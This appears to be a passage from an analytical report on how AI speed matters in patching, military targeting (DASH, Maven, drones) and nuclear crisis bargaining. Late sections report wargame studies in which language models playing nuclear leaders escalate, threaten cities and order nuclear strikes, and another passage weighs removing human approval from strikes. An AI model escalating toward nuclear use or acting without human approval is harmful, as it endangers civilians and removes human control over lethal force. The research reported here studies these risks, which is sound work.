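Attackers also need only one opening, much as a batch of parallel attempts needs only one success. If there are 20 flaws an attacker could find, and the defender independently has a 95 per cent chance of repairing each one first, at least one is left in 64 per cent of cases. By the same calculation, when 9 per cent of machines remain unpatched, an organisation with ten machines has a 61 per cent chance that at least one is unpatched. To bring this below 5 per cent, the unpatched share would have to fall to about 0.5 per cent.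 Organisations often patch their machines together, so the true risk to a given organisation may be lower, but an attacker who will accept any target can choose among thousands of organisations.

Early access helps most before the maker releases the software, because owners then don't have to install a patch. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) observes that risk builds up between when a company ships code and when somebody reviews it. If a model examines each change before release, the maker can wait an extra three hours for a weaker model to finish, and attackers never see the flaws it finds.

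For older software already on customers' machines, finding more flaws means issuing more patches. Microsoft patched more than 500 flaws in the first five months of 2026, according to The Record's *Microsoft on pace to break annual vulnerability record* (2026), and its security leadership said AI tools were driving a surge in discoveries across the industry. Microsoft expects known but unpatched flaws to accumulate for several years because repair is slower than discovery. A software maker with early access to a stronger model can limit this by first publishing patches for the flaws that a weaker model is most likely to find soon, then spacing out the rest so owners have time to install them.

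## Battlefield decision cycles

The time available for a military decision ranges from seconds to weeks. In a single war, a pilot in a dogfight may have a second or two to turn, a drone a few seconds for its final steering, staff minutes to choose targets, and headquarters days to plan a campaign. How much a faster model helps differs for each of these decisions.

### Boyd's cycle

John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot and instructor, described conflict as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, usually called the OODA loop. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft bank left (observe), recognises from training that it is trying to get behind him (orient), chooses a turn that prevents this (decide) and moves the stick (act). He then observes the enemy's response, and the cycle repeats.

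Boyd presented his ideas mainly on slides, many of which appear in *The Essence of Strategy* (Richards, 2017). He argued that a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better still, get inside the adversary's decision cycle. Suppose one commander needs 30 minutes for a cycle and the other needs 10. By the time the slower commander's order takes effect, the faster one may have changed the situation three times, so the order was meant for a situation that no longer exists. This is the stale-information problem again, but here the opponent makes the information stale on purpose. Boyd expected the slower side to become confused, then panic and collapse.

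Boyd drew his evidence from history, including combat between American and Soviet-built jets over Korea, the Mongol conquests and the German invasion of France in 1940. His slides also list failures of the fast armoured warfare used in France, including the Ardennes offensive of 1944–45. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* defends Boyd but accepts that his choice of cases was somewhat biased. It adds that critics often attack the four-step summary of the loop and overlook his fuller version. INFORMS (2010), an operations research society, likewise calls "the shorter OODA loop always wins" an oversimplification of his work.

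A fast cycle can also repeat a mistake more often. The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) warns that if the information is poor, or the side misreads it, faster processing may only hasten a bad decision. Suppose two sides have 12 missiles each. One fires every 5 minutes and picks a worthwhile target 40 per cent of the time, while the other fires every 15 minutes and picks one 80 per cent of the time. After an hour, the fast side has used all its missiles and made about five useful strikes, while the slow side has made about three. The slow side will have made nearly ten by the time it runs out, so the faster method is better only if the first hour decides the battle.

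Boyd devised the OODA loop for a duel between two pilots, and Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that it applies much beyond that. A large force contains many people who work at different speeds and depend on one another. Daniels also argues that acting at the best moment can matter more than acting as soon as possible.

### Seconds: dogfights and drones

Air combat fits Boyd's idea best, and small, fast programs have done well at it. In the 2020 AlphaDogfight trials, held by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, programs flew simulated F-16s against each other. The winning program, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, an advantage it wouldn't have in real combat.

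In flight tests from December 2022, DARPA and the US Air Force let similar programs fly the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023 it manoeuvred at close range against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots stayed on board the X-62A, and DARPA did not publish a score. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested a program from the German company Helsing in a Gripen E fighter. The program manoeuvred against a distant opponent and advised the pilot when to fire. These tests show that programs can control a real fighter in such encounters, but not how well they would perform in a war.

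A large remote language model would be too slow for dogfighting. An aircraft turning at 15 degrees a second turns about 16 degrees in the 1.1 seconds that GPT-6 Astra typically takes to produce its first token in fast mode. The dogfighting programs avoid this delay by training beforehand in many simulated fights, so during the fight they only have to run a small network.

In Ukraine, the obstacle is often the radio link between a drone and its operator, because jamming can cut it just before the drone reaches its target, when the operator most needs to steer. Both sides have therefore fielded drones that can finish the attack themselves. The operator marks a vehicle on the video feed, and an on-board program tracks it from frame to frame. Claims about how much this raises the hit rate come largely from manufacturers and officials, who have reasons to present it favourably.

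A drone that has lost its link near a target has little time to run a large model. Suppose it is flying at 25 metres a second and loses the link 300 metres away, which leaves it 12 seconds. Suppose also that its camera takes 30 pictures a second and its computer reads 100 gigabytes a second from memory. Between two pictures it can read 3.3 gigabytes, enough for one pass through a network of 3.3 billion weights stored at 8 bits each. A model with 70 billion weights would take 0.7 seconds for each pass, even if it fitted on board. A car driving at 15 metres a second moves more than 10 metres in that time.

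Chips in a distant data centre can't help this drone once it loses its link, however many there are. They can help before launch, by training the drone's small network or distilling a larger model into it. After that, the better drone is the one whose on-board program recognises the target more reliably within its limits of weight and power. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing an optical fibre, which keeps a remote operator or model connected, but a remote model still has to answer in time.

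### Minutes: the DASH experiments

A planning staff has time to compare several options. The US Air Force has tested AI at this work since 2025 in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the first experiment, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, battle managers (who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation) worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with prototype software that companies had built during the event. The Air Force claimed that the software made the battle managers seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

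DASH 2, in July 2025, concerned the choice of a weapon for a given target, which may involve an aircraft, a supporting aircraft, an intelligence plane and a data link. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude, who said that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about 8 seconds. The software was therefore about 400 times faster per plan, but some of its plans were not viable. He said the errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather.

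Other accounts of the same experiment give different figures. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the speed gain at 16-fold, and a participant said the process took about 10 minutes without AI. But Henley says in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software needed less than 10 seconds, so a 16-fold gain implies that people needed under three minutes. The officers were probably timing different parts of the work, so the 400-fold figure isn't a reliable measure of how much sooner a commander could act.

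Ohlund also said that the software made errors about as often as people did. This is compatible with the general's warning, because human plans fail too. About 70 per cent of the recommendations from one company's software were valid, and a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent. The developers had only two weeks to write the software.

Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute each, a person would need five hours to check the solutions to a single problem. The software ranked its solutions, so a battle manager could look at only the first few, but then the rest would add little.

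The task in DASH 3, in September 2025, was to produce complete courses of action, such as how to strike a distant target or move aircraft from a damaged base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were valid.

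That comparison favours the machines in several ways. It sets the best of several tools against people in general. The people were mostly trained in air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare, and one person had only two years' training. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that the organisers deliberately put the people under stress. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. The company with the best tool had rewritten the text and reorganised the spreadsheets so its software could use them, which an army might not have time to do when the facts change during a battle. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

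The share of valid plans affects speed as well as quality, because somebody has to check each plan and start again if it fails. If writing a plan takes w minutes, checking it takes c, and a fraction v of plans are valid, then

average time to a valid plan = (w + c) / v

The table assumes that a check takes 5 minutes and always finds the errors. The table is only an illustration, because its first three rows use figures from DASH 2 and DASH 3, which set different tasks. The last row assumes that a weaker model matches the best tool by reasoning for 15 times as long, the rough penalty estimated earlier.

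| Planner | Time to write | Share valid | Average time to a valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 19 minutes | 48% | 50 minutes |
| Fast tool | 8 seconds | 70% | 7.3 minutes |
| Slower, more accurate tool | 1 minute | 97% | 6.2 minutes |
| Weaker model reasoning for longer | 15 minutes | 97% | 20.6 minutes |

The more accurate tool wins even though it writes plans more slowly, because people waste less time checking bad ones. If checking a plan took less than about two minutes, the faster tool would win. The weaker model is well behind both tools but far ahead of the human staff.

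According to Breaking Defense, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, making one instantaneous would save less than 8 per cent of the total time. An experiment in May 2026 therefore combined three tools, which identified what was happening, matched weapons or other capabilities to it and generated courses of action. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, a participating captain said that the tools let his team complete five or six taskings in the time one had previously taken, 50 minutes to an hour. This is one officer's estimate, and the Air Force was still analysing the data. Even so, a five- or sixfold gain across several steps is more informative about the whole process than a 400-fold gain on one step.

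### Targets proposed and targets checked

The US military used AI on a much larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System, built mainly by the software company Palantir, combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar signals and other data on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, image-recognition models mark possible targets, and a person can check the label. The system then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could attack, taking account of distance, fuel and time. The user selects one and orders the strike. Language models, until recently Anthropic's Claude, answer questions about the data and help develop plans.

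CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as were possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. An opinion article in Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, cites a Washington Post report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, up from fewer than 100 before AI. This is a processing rate, so it does not show that anyone examined 5,000 targets a day or that all of them were sound.

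Public accounts give the number of targets the system processed and the number US forces struck, but not the number a person properly checked. Klare writes that officers supposedly review every target before a strike. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), it is unclear exactly how US forces have used the system.

A faster pace leaves less time to check each target. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people were on duty around the clock and only checked targets, they would have roughly 29 minutes of one person's time for each of 1,000 targets in a day, or less than 6 minutes for each of 5,000. The real operation in Iran surely had more than 20 reviewers, and they could have checked many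 of the first day's targets before the war. But an army that uses automation to reduce its staff also has fewer people who might notice an error.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary American assessment found that intelligence maps did not show that a former military building had become a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part, and officials told The New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. The reported mistake shows a limit to faster analysis, because a model using an outdated map can select the wrong building at any speed. Catching such an error requires someone to take the time to check newer images.

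A weaker model running on many chips could do much of the work of finding fixed targets, because the job is easy to split among copies. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its pictures. About 31,000 copies of a model working at that analyst's pace would finish in a day. If each of 5,000 possible targets needed 150 seconds of further reasoning, 100 copies would get through them in about two hours. That delay matters little for an airfield, but a mobile missile launcher may have moved by then.

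### Where the time in one strike goes

In a hypothetical strike on such a launcher 200 kilometres away, the model takes one minute to plan the attack, the upper limit reported for DASH 3. The other times are assumptions. Sensors need 5 minutes to find and identify the launcher, a commander needs 10 minutes to approve the strike, and sending the orders takes 1 minute. A missile flying at 800 kilometres an hour arrives 15 minutes after launch.

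Suppose also that the launcher stays for 30 minutes on average and, like the intruder in the earlier model, is equally likely to move in any given minute. The chance that it is still there after T minutes is then e^(−T/30), shown in the last row of the table. The other rows are in minutes.

| Step | Original model | Model 10 times as fast | Weaker model, 15 times as slow | Original model without approval |
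|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Model | 1 | 0.1 | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Communication | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weapon flight | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 32 | 31.1 | 46 | 22 |
| Chance that the target is still there | 34% | 35% | 22% | 48% |

A tenfold faster model saves 54 seconds, less than 3 per cent of the total. Launching the missile from 12 kilometres closer to the target would save as much. If an aircraft were already overhead and its bomb fell for 30 seconds, the total would be 17.5 minutes, and the faster model would still save only about 5 per cent.

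Replacing the one-minute model with a weaker one that needs 15 minutes does much more harm, because planning then becomes one of the two longest steps. The weaker side can recover most of the loss with a fast mode that cuts those 15 minutes to about one. The two sides would then be nearly equal, and further speed would again help little.

Much of Maven's benefit appears to come from the other steps. Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. A model that analysed ten times as fast would have saved them less than 3 per cent of their time. Putting the data on one map can reduce the time spent gathering it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that people had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

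### Removing human approval

Removing the commander's approval in this example saves 10 minutes, 11 times as much as the faster model does, and raises the chance of reaching the launcher in time from 34 to 48 per cent. The case for removing approval is even stronger in defence, because a ship with less than a minute before a missile hits can't wait 10 minutes for permission to fire. Warships already have guns that can engage incoming missiles automatically. A drone that has lost its link can't receive permission, although its operator may have approved the target while the link still worked. An army that requires human approval may also have to fight one that doesn't.

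Supporters of removal can add that human review may already be weak. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the habit of relying on what the machine tells us. In Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, experts say that oversight is turning into a rubber stamp. Johnson (2022) warns that when software prepares the analysis a person uses to decide, the line between the machine's prediction and the person's judgement blurs.

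Whether weak review should be abolished or improved depends on how many wrong targets a good reviewer would catch. Suppose the software proposes 90 launchers and 10 misidentified civilian buildings as targets. Unlike the buildings, the launchers may leave.

| Approval | Launchers hit | Civilian buildings hit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 10 |
| 10 minutes, catches 9 errors in 10 | 31 | 1 |
| 10 minutes, catches 1 error in 10 | 31 | 9 |

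Careful review results in 12 fewer strikes on launchers and nine fewer on civilian buildings. The rubber stamp is almost the worst arrangement, since it takes just as long and prevents only one strike on a civilian building. If the software misidentified one target in 1,000 instead of one in ten, approval would prevent very few wrong strikes and would still let many launchers escape. The argument for removing approval therefore depends on evidence that the software is that reliable in war, which the DASH results do not provide. In DASH 3, a simulation with carefully prepared data, even the best tool's plans failed 3 per cent of the time.

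Many opponents of removing human approval would still object if the numbers supported it. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, argues in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that a human should make "life-or-death decisions". In the same article, Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence institute, says commanders feel greater pressure to create targets quickly but should not "put speed over humanity". Daniels points out that governments also want a person to remain liable when a system makes a targeting error. General Claude expects people to keep checking plans and making the decision for the foreseeable future.

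The dispute has already affected which models the US military can use. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its contractors to remove Claude from their military products. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that other models could not easily be switched on in classified systems. A military can therefore lose time by depending on one strong model, regardless of how quickly that model answers.

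Some of the approval time can overlap with other steps. If the missile can receive an abort order, the commander can launch it first and review the target during the 15-minute flight. The strike then takes 22 minutes, as it would without approval, and a careful reviewer still catches nine errors in ten. Each caught error uses up a missile. Launching first is similar to isolating a suspicious computer before analysing the alarm, but it is riskier because the commander cannot call the missile back if the enemy jams the abort order. A missile that turns away unless it receives a confirmation would be safer for civilians, but the enemy could defeat it by jamming.

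### Days: planning a campaign

Campaign planning leaves the most time for long reasoning, because a staff decides over days or weeks which objectives to pursue, in what order and with which forces. If a stronger model needs one hour to analyse a plan and a weaker one needs 15 hours, both finish well within a 72-hour planning period, so the forces relying on the weaker model may start no later than the other side's. But the weaker model can produce an equally good plan only if it reaches that quality before its gains from further reasoning level off.

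AI may also shorten planning. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet citing The Washington Post, quotes a source who said that Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". According to the Rudaw article, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 analysts took six months to prepare a thousand targets in the 2003 war, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in the 2026 war. That would be a 13-fold reduction in time and a 650- to 1,300-fold reduction in labour. Palantir sells the system, and Sankar's comparison doesn't cover whether the targets were checked equally well. Target lists are also only part of a campaign plan.

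Extra computation can be used to simulate battles, with many copies of a model playing the enemy in different ways. A senior Air Force official expects AI to transform wargames in the coming years (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). But a simulation can pass bad plans, so if good plans are rare, many of the plans that pass will be bad, no matter how many are generated.

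In *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, which pays particular attention to the experimental planning system COA-GPT, Gallitelli (2025) warns against relying too much on numerical measures, citing the American "body count" in Vietnam. If a model is given the wrong measure of success, 15 hours of reasoning will produce a thorough plan for the wrong goal. The Air Force's experiments are moving towards this kind of problem. Ohlund says in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) that participants now face ambiguous situations in which they must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect.

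A weaker side can also try to slow the war down, as guerrilla forces have often done, so that its longer reasoning matters less, but this works only if the enemy lets it. Once fighting begins, a staff has to revise its plan as reports arrive. If reports come in at eight in the evening and new orders have to go out at six the next morning, the model has ten hours. The stronger model can finish its analysis in one hour, which leaves nine for people to question it. The weaker model needs 15 hours, so it would still be working when the orders were due.

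## Crisis bargaining between states

Most disputes between states end without a battle. The governments exchange offers, threats and military moves until one gives way or both accept a compromise, and they fight only if bargaining fails. Here too, a government that decides slowly can end up worse off against a faster opponent, but one that is able to wait may get better terms.

### What waiting costs each side

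In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model of two parties, A and B, who have to divide a prize. A proposes a split. If B refuses, B makes a counter-offer in the next round, and they continue in turn until somebody accepts. The prize loses value while they argue. If it keeps a fraction δ_A of its value to A from one round to the next, and δ_B of its value to B, then

A's share = (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A·δ_B)

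Suppose a round lasts a day, and sanctions and mobilised troops cost A 1 per cent of the prize's value each day and B 3 per cent. If A makes the first offer, it gets 76 per cent of the prize, and B accepts at once because holding out would bring nothing better. A would still get 75 per cent if B made the first offer. A would also get 75 per cent if the two sides exchanged offers every minute, so giving both governments faster advisers would hardly change the terms.

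Reply speed matters much more if only one side is fast. Suppose A needs a hours to prepare a counter-offer, B needs b hours, and each hour of waiting hurts both equally. As long as these delays reduce the prize's value only slightly, A's share is roughly b / (a + b). If A needs 15 hours and B needs one, A gets only about 6 per cent, because refusing an offer means a much longer wait for A than for B.

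Slowness is different from patience, which in this bargaining model means losing little by waiting. If B lost 30 times as much per hour of waiting as A did, A would get two-thirds of the prize despite replying 15 times more slowly. Governments also spend time on consultation that no AI model can shorten. If each government needs 12 hours for consultation, and A's AI model then takes 150 seconds while B's takes 10, A gets 49.9 per cent of the prize.

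### Leaving the other side the last chance

Rubinstein's bargainers can always reconsider, but Schelling argues in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, that a government may gain more by making it impossible for itself to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy has to decide whether to advance into a certain fight. Schelling borrows the doctrine of the "last clear chance" from accident law. There is often a period before a collision when only one driver can still avoid it. If neither side wants a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that has arranged matters in its favour and left its opponent the last chance to stop.

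Speed helps a state commit first. If two states want the same empty island, the one that lands troops first leaves the other to choose between accepting the loss and starting a war. But a commitment only works if the opponent learns of it before making its own. Suppose one side needs 10 seconds to decide, the other needs 150, and a message takes five minutes to arrive and be understood. The slower side commits 160 seconds before it learns that the faster side already has, and both are then bound to fight. If the decisions took one hour and 15 hours instead, the message would arrive almost 14 hours before the slower side decided, and the faster side would probably get what it wanted.

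Slow reactions can even be an advantage. Imagine two warships heading for each other, one of which needs 150 seconds to change course while the other needs 10. From 150 seconds before impact until 10 seconds before, only the quicker ship can prevent the collision, so by Schelling's argument its captain has to give way. This helps the slower ship only if the quicker ship's captain knows how slow it is. Otherwise he may wait for it to turn until it is too late for either ship to avoid the collision.

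A state can also leave its enemy the last chance to avoid war by making its own response automatic. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat a nuclear missile launched from Cuba at any country in the Americas as a Soviet attack and retaliate in full. Schelling observes that a government would more readily carry out such a threat on impulse than after reflection. He accepts that these displays can impress an enemy, but doubts that a responsible government can rely on them for long.

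AI would make an automatic response easier to build. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, who found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. But if nobody can stop an automatic response in time, nobody can stop one triggered by a false alarm either.

### Why states sometimes fight anyway

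War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would normally prefer some settlement to war. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that rational governments miss such settlements for essentially two reasons.

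Private information is one reason bargaining can fail. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to exaggerate. If A knows that its chance of winning is 85 per cent, it will refuse anything below 75 per cent of what is in dispute. B, which still believes A's chance is 60 per cent, will concede no more than 70 per cent and may take A's claims for a bluff.

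The other is that a government may be unable to bind itself to keep an agreement. An advantage from striking first can create this problem. Let a surprise attack add 15 percentage points to the attacker's chance of winning. A now expects 65 from attacking, so it will not settle for less, while B expects 45 from attacking and will leave A no more than 55. No division satisfies both, even though each knows exactly how strong the other is. In general, with f the number of points that striking first adds and c_A and c_B the costs of fighting, there is no peaceful settlement that both sides will keep if

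f > (c_A + c_B) / 2

A faster military system raises f if it can destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy responds, and lowers f if it helps the side under attack move or hide its weapons in time. These effects depend on each side's speed relative to the other's, so a state that falls behind has reason to fear attack, and its opponent has reason to worry that the slower state will attack first out of fear.

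Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in pre-emptive attacks and in preventive wars, in which a declining state fights now because it expects to be weaker later. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies this to a race to build AI far more capable than people. Its author thinks that both of Fearon's causes, especially the inability to make binding promises, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds such AI. The time pressure here would build up over months or years, so the seconds a model takes to answer would not matter.

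Waiting can help a government in a crisis because some of its opponent's private information is revealed only as the crisis goes on. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its opponent would really fight, and that a bluffing opponent has a 50 per cent chance of backing down each day. If the opponent hasn't backed down after three days, the chance that it would fight has risen to 67 per cent, and after five days to 89 per cent. No amount of computation on the first day could have produced that evidence. A government with a slower model and a good understanding of its opponent may therefore do better than one that settles on an interpretation in the first ten seconds.

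### Minutes for a launch decision, days for Cuba

The shortest deadline in a nuclear crisis begins when one side detects incoming missiles. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take 15 or less. Suppose a government that wants to launch its own missiles before they are hit needs 5 minutes to detect and confirm the attack, 5 to reach and brief the leader, and 10 to send the order and launch. With a 30-minute flight, the leader has 10 minutes to decide. With a 15-minute flight, the enemy's warheads land 5 minutes before the government's missiles could leave, even if the leader decides instantly.

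At 80 tokens a second, a model can write 48,000 tokens in 10 minutes, or about 36,000 words. A leader who reads 250 words a minute could read 7 per cent of that in 10 minutes, with no time left to discuss it. If the stronger side's model takes 10 seconds to produce its assessment and the weaker side's takes 150, both assessments arrive in time, though the weaker side's takes a quarter of its leader's 10 minutes. If the models take one minute and 15 minutes instead, the weaker side's leader has to decide without the assessment.

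More reasoning might not reveal a false alarm. Real attacks are so rare that most alarms, even from a good warning system, are false. Suppose one suspicious event in 1,000 is an attack, and the system sounds the alarm for 99 per cent of attacks and 1 per cent of the other events. The chance that an alarm is real is then only 9 per cent. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Ground radar later found nothing, which confirmed his judgment. A state whose forces can survive an attack, for example on hidden submarines, can wait for such evidence instead of deciding within the 10 minutes.

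The Cuban missile crisis unfolded much more slowly. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October 1962, and Khrushchev agreed to remove them on 28 October. According to Payne, the recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisory group lasted 43 hours and contain 260,000 words. A model writing 80 tokens a second could produce that many words in 72 minutes, and one 15 times slower would need 18 hours. Both would fit easily into 13 days, so the quality of the advice would have mattered far more than its speed.

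Kennedy created some of that time himself by keeping the discovery secret for six days while his advisers argued, and then choosing a naval blockade over an immediate air strike, which gave Khrushchev time to reply. A government under missile attack can't delay the deadline in this way, but in a slower crisis governments can set deadlines as part of the bargaining. In July 1914, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer an ultimatum. Serbia accepted most of the demands just before the time ran out, and Austria-Hungary declared war three days later.

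The side with the faster model has a reason to set short deadlines. If its analysis takes one hour and its opponent's takes 15, a 10-hour ultimatum forces the opponent to answer before finishing its own analysis. The faster side then risks mistaking an opponent that has run out of time for one that has decided to fight.

### Language models facing a deadline

Payne, who works at King's College London, tested how models behave in such crises. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which could be different. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended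 the game.

Nine games had no deadline in the story, though they stopped after 40 turns at most. In the other 12, the models were told that the game would end after a fixed number of turns (between 12 and 20) and that whoever held more territory at the end would win. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
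|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, which its opponents exploited, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it reasoned that it was behind and that "there is no future turn to recover", then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and mistook GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities with nuclear attack and won. Claude had predicted its opponents' moves more accurately than the other two models across the tournament, but here it relied on GPT-5.2's earlier behavior, which the end of the game gave GPT-5.2 a reason to change.

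GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war in two games, both times because a random accident built into the simulation replaced the action it had chosen with a more extreme one. Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions told it that the side striking first would probably survive.

Payne attributes the change mainly to the deadline but concedes that he cannot fully separate its effect from that of the stories. The deadline games also involved more frightening situations, including a plot to overthrow the government, which came with the instruction that "all options must be considered". To support his view, he reports that GPT-5.2 held back even in the first-strike story when the game did not enforce the deadline, though he gives no count of such games. There were also few games overall, and if deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall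 in the deadline games by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

These deadlines limited only the number of turns. The crisis paused on each turn while a model reasoned for as long as it needed, so the study shows how models react to knowing that a contest will end, but it does not show how a slow model fares against a fast one. If the crisis had continued while models reasoned, a model that took 15 times as long per decision would have made one move in a 15-turn game.

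Threats seldom worked in the games. After an action at the nuclear level, including warnings, the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time, and no model made even a symbolic concession. The rules may partly explain this. Escalation gained territory, so conceding put a side at a disadvantage. The advantage Schelling described also depends on the opponent seeing a commitment before choosing, which was impossible because both sides moved simultaneously.

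### Machine speed in a human wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which people made the decisions in a conventional conflict involving autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much freedom their machines had in order to signal resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert. Signalling resolve this way leaves people less time to correct a mistake, which raises the risk of an accident.

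RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting deterrence signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. A side could then lose because its system was fast, if the system mistook a pause for preparation for an attack and responded before a person recognised it as an offer to de-escalate. The finding is exploratory and comes from one wargame, and the systems of 2020 were worse at interpreting diplomatic messages than today's language models.

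Early experiments with language models found a tendency to escalate. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) ran a wargame with agents based on five models then on the market, and Payne reports that several of the models tended to escalate. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by the scenario's wording. Developers have since replaced all of the models in both studies, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

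None of these experiments shows what a real leader would do. A model that starts a nuclear war in a game loses nothing, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev believed that they, their families and their countries might not survive. Payne suggests that fear may be part of why no government has used nuclear weapons since 1945, and that models may lack that fear. He adds that the record is too short to show how firm this restraint is, because every crisis so far happens to have ended without nuclear use. The language-model games also put the model in the leader's place, but a government is more likely to use it as an adviser, and a frightened leader might ignore its advice or rely on it too much.

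### Whether AI advice leaves more time or less

Many writers expect AI to leave leaders less time to decide. In his review of earlier work, Payne cites Paul Scharre, who warns that algorithms may outpace human deliberation, and James Johnson, who argues that shorter decision times could undermine the careful signalling that nuclear stability depends on. In a separate article, Johnson calls AI decision support "fundamentally destabilizing" because it would replace human empathy, intuition and critical thinking. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a related fear of "flash wars", which fast autonomous weapons could start before anyone intended to fight.

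AI could also make pre-emption more tempting without making any decision itself. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported that experts convened by RAND worried that better sensors and faster analysis might persuade a country that an enemy could find its nuclear weapons. In the bargaining example, this would raise f, the advantage of striking first. The experts also worried that commanders might launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received false information. According to RAND, many of them thought an adversary could subvert even a very capable system by hacking it or manipulating its inputs.

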